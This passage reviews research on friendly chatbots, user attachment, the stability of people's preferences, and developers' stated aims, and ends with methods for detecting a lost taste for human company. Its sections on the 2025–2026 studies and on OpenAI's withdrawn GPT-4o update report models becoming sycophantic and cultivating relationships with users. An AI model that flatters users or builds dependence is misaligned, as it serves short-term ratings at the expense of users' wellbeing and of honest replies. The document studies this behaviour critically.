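Social media companies choose which of other people's content to show, while a chatbot's developer can shape its whole manner towards the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people respond over time to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. They altered the internal activity of an existing language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and took a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or political ones.

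After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the unfriendly ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting advantage of friendliness almost threefold. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while those of the unfriendly versions rose by 0.19. So about half of the change came from people discovering that they liked a plainer chatbot more than they had thought, which looks like learning. Friendliness made no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot.

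People grew more attached to the chatbot over the month. Those using friendly versions reported more sadness when their conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and this gap widened with time. By the end, they were also more inclined to seek out AI companions in future. But people in every group came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and this happened faster with the friendly versions.

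Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to people's emotional or social health after four weeks. Their measures covered depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and contact with friends and family. The estimates make an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health, or 0.10 in social health, unlikely. People felt slightly better just after talking to a friendly version than after an unfriendly one, but this effect also faded. Those who discussed personal subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

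The researchers interpret these results through the distinction between wanting and liking that Berridge drew in his work on rats. They sorted participants by whether their sadness at parting and their enjoyment had risen or fallen over the month:

| Enjoyment | Sadness at parting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Did not rise | 13.8% |
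| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

People in the last row wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Some of the 23 per cent would land in that row by chance, because ratings vary from week to week. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more informative and suggests a modest effect. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of an unfriendly one, about one more showed this pattern. When people used the friendly version to talk about personal matters, the figure was one in 11.

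Whether sadness at parting measures wanting is also debatable. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to say goodbye to someone without craving their company. Long friendships also lose their novelty as attachment deepens, and people don't usually think this harms the friends. Kirk and colleagues reply that friends gain something from the friendship, whereas participants in their study felt less understood over time and were no healthier at the end.

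These findings do not show that friendly chatbots damaged people's tastes. Participants tired of them somewhat, but people tire of most new things, and a few weeks' break might have restored the pleasure. If the chatbots had spoiled people's enjoyment of human company, one might expect loneliness to have increased more among those with friendly versions, and it did not. But ten minutes a day for a month may be too little to cause such damage, and many people use AI companions for far longer.

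### Choosing whom to confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked more directly whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to. With help from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, they studied 981 people who used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters, or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

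| Conversations | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The last row shows that people came to want to confide in ChatGPT only if they had tried something close to confiding in it, or had at least been free to. Getting used to ChatGPT was not enough.

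The first column shows that 31.6 per cent of one group and 20.2 per cent of another already wanted to confide in an AI at the start, although random assignment should have produced groups with similar preferences. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. A more likely cause is the exclusion of people who missed too many tasks or surveys, which left only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjust for initial preferences and still find a clear difference between the groups, but the rise may apply mainly to people who were willing to carry on.

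There is fairly good evidence that some of the change was learning. In two shorter experiments, the same researchers asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather tell an AI or a stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute chat with one or the other. People who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as those who had wanted an AI did before the chat. They seem to have corrected an overly pessimistic guess, like the participants who bought an imaginary fruit.

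People who try one option still don't know what the other is like. After the chat, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. The researchers had assigned partners at random, so a good part of people's later preference depended on chance. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly did not rate their conversation higher than other people rated theirs with strangers. They had learned that the AI was better than they feared, but not that it was better than a person.

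The fall in the share of people who would choose a human is harder to explain as learning, because a month of talking to ChatGPT gave them no new information about their friends. They may have enjoyed confiding in friends as much as ever and merely gained another good option. Or they may have got used to a listener who is always free and never bored, and begun to find their friends disappointing. Anyone who thinks friendship is good for people would consider the second a loss. The trial cannot show which happened, because participants only said whom they would choose. It did not measure how much they enjoyed talking to a friend before and after, or whether they went on to do it less.

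### Evidence that preferences are a fair guide

The trials so far give reasons to distrust what people choose, but there are also reasons to distrust the obvious alternative, asking them what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. For each person, the researchers gave one copy of the system the person's choices and another copy the written instructions, and had both predict what the person would choose from 13 new pairs.

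The system that had seen 13 of a person's choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the system given the person's own written instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. Without any information about the person, it was right 65 per cent of the time. Two well-chosen examples of a person's choices were enough to match their instructions. When the AI wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, its predictions were about as good as those based on the choices, so people seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. They also picked the method that suited them better hardly more often than by chance.

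This is an advantage for learning from choices, but at three percentage points it is small. It does not help much with lost tastes, because the researchers counted a prediction as right if it matched what the person chose later in the same session. Predictions about someone whose tastes had already been damaged would still score well, because that person would choose consistently throughout the session. Ellis and Huang leave open what to do when people's choices conflict with what they want, for instance because they are impatient. A long record of choices might be more useful than a short one, because if it went back far enough it could include evidence of lost tastes, such as Darwin's former habit of taking Milton everywhere.

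People's stated wishes can also be very stable. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, followed up with 530 people from 52 countries who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. Shown their own statements about 22 months later, 92.0 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The share who used AI language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent in that time, so a lack of experience does not explain the agreement.

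Showing people their old statements was a good idea because they did not have to rely on memory, but it also made agreement easy. Most people would agree with a sensible paragraph they had written themselves. Almost half of the participants made changes when given the chance, though usually small ones. Asking them to write a new statement before they saw the old one would have been a harder test. Someone can also want the same things from an AI system for years and still lose the taste for other things while using it.

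The same experiment also shows that ratings can lead a system astray even when people's wishes are stable. The researchers trained a model on the ratings people gave in 2023. People generally preferred the result to the original model, but it had also become more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily, and it tried harder to befriend them. Both traits were associated with higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for people's tendency to prefer longer answers. The written statements probably included few requests for flattery. If the four-week trial is a guide, people would have found the extra friendliness less appealing after 20 conversations.

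People's ratings can also differ from their behaviour. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, each person talked to four models side by side. The model they rated highest was the one they spoke to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A company that treated attention as approval would often have picked the wrong model.

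Moral judgements, at least about hard cases, are less stable than these statements. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, and over about two weeks people gave a different answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They changed their answers more often when the considerations on each side were closely balanced. Models trained on the least consistent people's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher when predicting those people's other answers, and these errors tended to become more frequent over time.

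Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations, such as how many years of life a transplant would add. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the rest. A system should follow their later answers if they worked out what mattered and their earlier ones if they got tired, but the answers look the same either way.

### What developers say they aim for

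In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published that August, OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long conversations. But it said it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits measure whether people want to use ChatGPT, and the people in the four-week trial who grew more attached to a chatbot they liked less would presumably have come back too.

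Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, discusses the problem at more length. It says a product can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend is good for them and not out of compulsion. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while also caring whether the person has other sources of support.

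Like Bruckner's test for sour grapes, reflective endorsement does not detect a loss that the person has not noticed. The advice about other sources of support is more promising. It helps people keep up their friendships, just as a volume of verse in Darwin's monthly parcel would help keep up a taste for poetry, and nobody has to decide first whether those friendships are better than a chatbot.

These documents describe what the companies intend, but their products may differ. Kirk and colleagues had an AI system score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for how much their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. By 2025 the typical model was about halfway between neutral and the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment in their trial. Anthropic's constitution came later, so the scores can't show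 its effect.

### How to detect a damaged taste

Suppose a woman used to tell a friend about her worries and now tells a chatbot. The invented scores out of 10 below show how much she enjoys each kind of conversation.

| | Friend, before | Friend, now | Chatbot, before | Chatbot, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has learned what the chatbot offers | 7 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| She has lost some of her enjoyment of friends | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
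| Her taste has merely changed | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

In every row she used to prefer her friend and now prefers the chatbot, so her choices don't show which row describes her. The company that makes the chatbot normally sees only the last two columns. These could still be informative, because in the second row she uses the chatbot more but enjoys it no more than before. A company that noticed this pattern would have a reason to investigate the other columns. To distinguish learning from mere change, it would have to ask her how much she still enjoys talking to her friend.

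#### Delayed ratings

The easiest measure is to ask for ratings later. A company could give ratings of the twentieth conversation more weight than ratings of the first, or ask people a month afterwards whether a conversation had done them any good. This would catch charm that wears off and advice that turns out badly. Letting a tempting moment pass before offering a choice would also help. In the phone trial, some people who reached a limit had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that even a short wait can be enough if temptation fades quickly. But waiting would not reveal that someone had lost a taste if they were content without it, because their answer would stay the same.

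#### Breaks from use

A break can show whether a lost pleasure comes back. If the woman stopped using the chatbot for a month and her enjoyment of her friend rose from 3 to 6, that would be good evidence that the chatbot had been dulling it. The Facebook trials show that many people will take a break of this length for money, and a company could offer one to randomly chosen users. It should ask them how much they enjoy other things during the break, as well as whether they miss the product. Breaks weaken good habits too, so if people wanted the product less afterwards, that alone would prove little.

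A break may also be too short for an old taste to return. The lapsed reader had to practise for two years before she preferred poetry again, and no company is likely to wait that long. A trial would better test whether the taste could recover if people took up the old activity during the break instead of only avoiding the new one.

#### Asking former users

People who gave up a product long ago have had more time to recover, and they can compare life with and without it. They might say that they enjoy long books again, or that they feel cut off from their friends. Companies seldom have much reason to ask them. But most former users left because they were unhappy with the product, so their opinion of it will be worse than average. Researchers could get a fairer sample by choosing users at random and paying them to leave. Former users may also exaggerate how bad things were, as patients sometimes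 do, so it would be better to compare their present answers with ratings they gave while still using the product.

All these measures require a company to know something about people's lives outside its product, which some people will not want to share. A company could try to infer it from their conversations, but people find that less acceptable than being asked. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found various ways for an AI system to learn about them. Methods that ask people directly averaged 74.2 out of 100, and methods that draw conclusions from things like chat history averaged 52.5.
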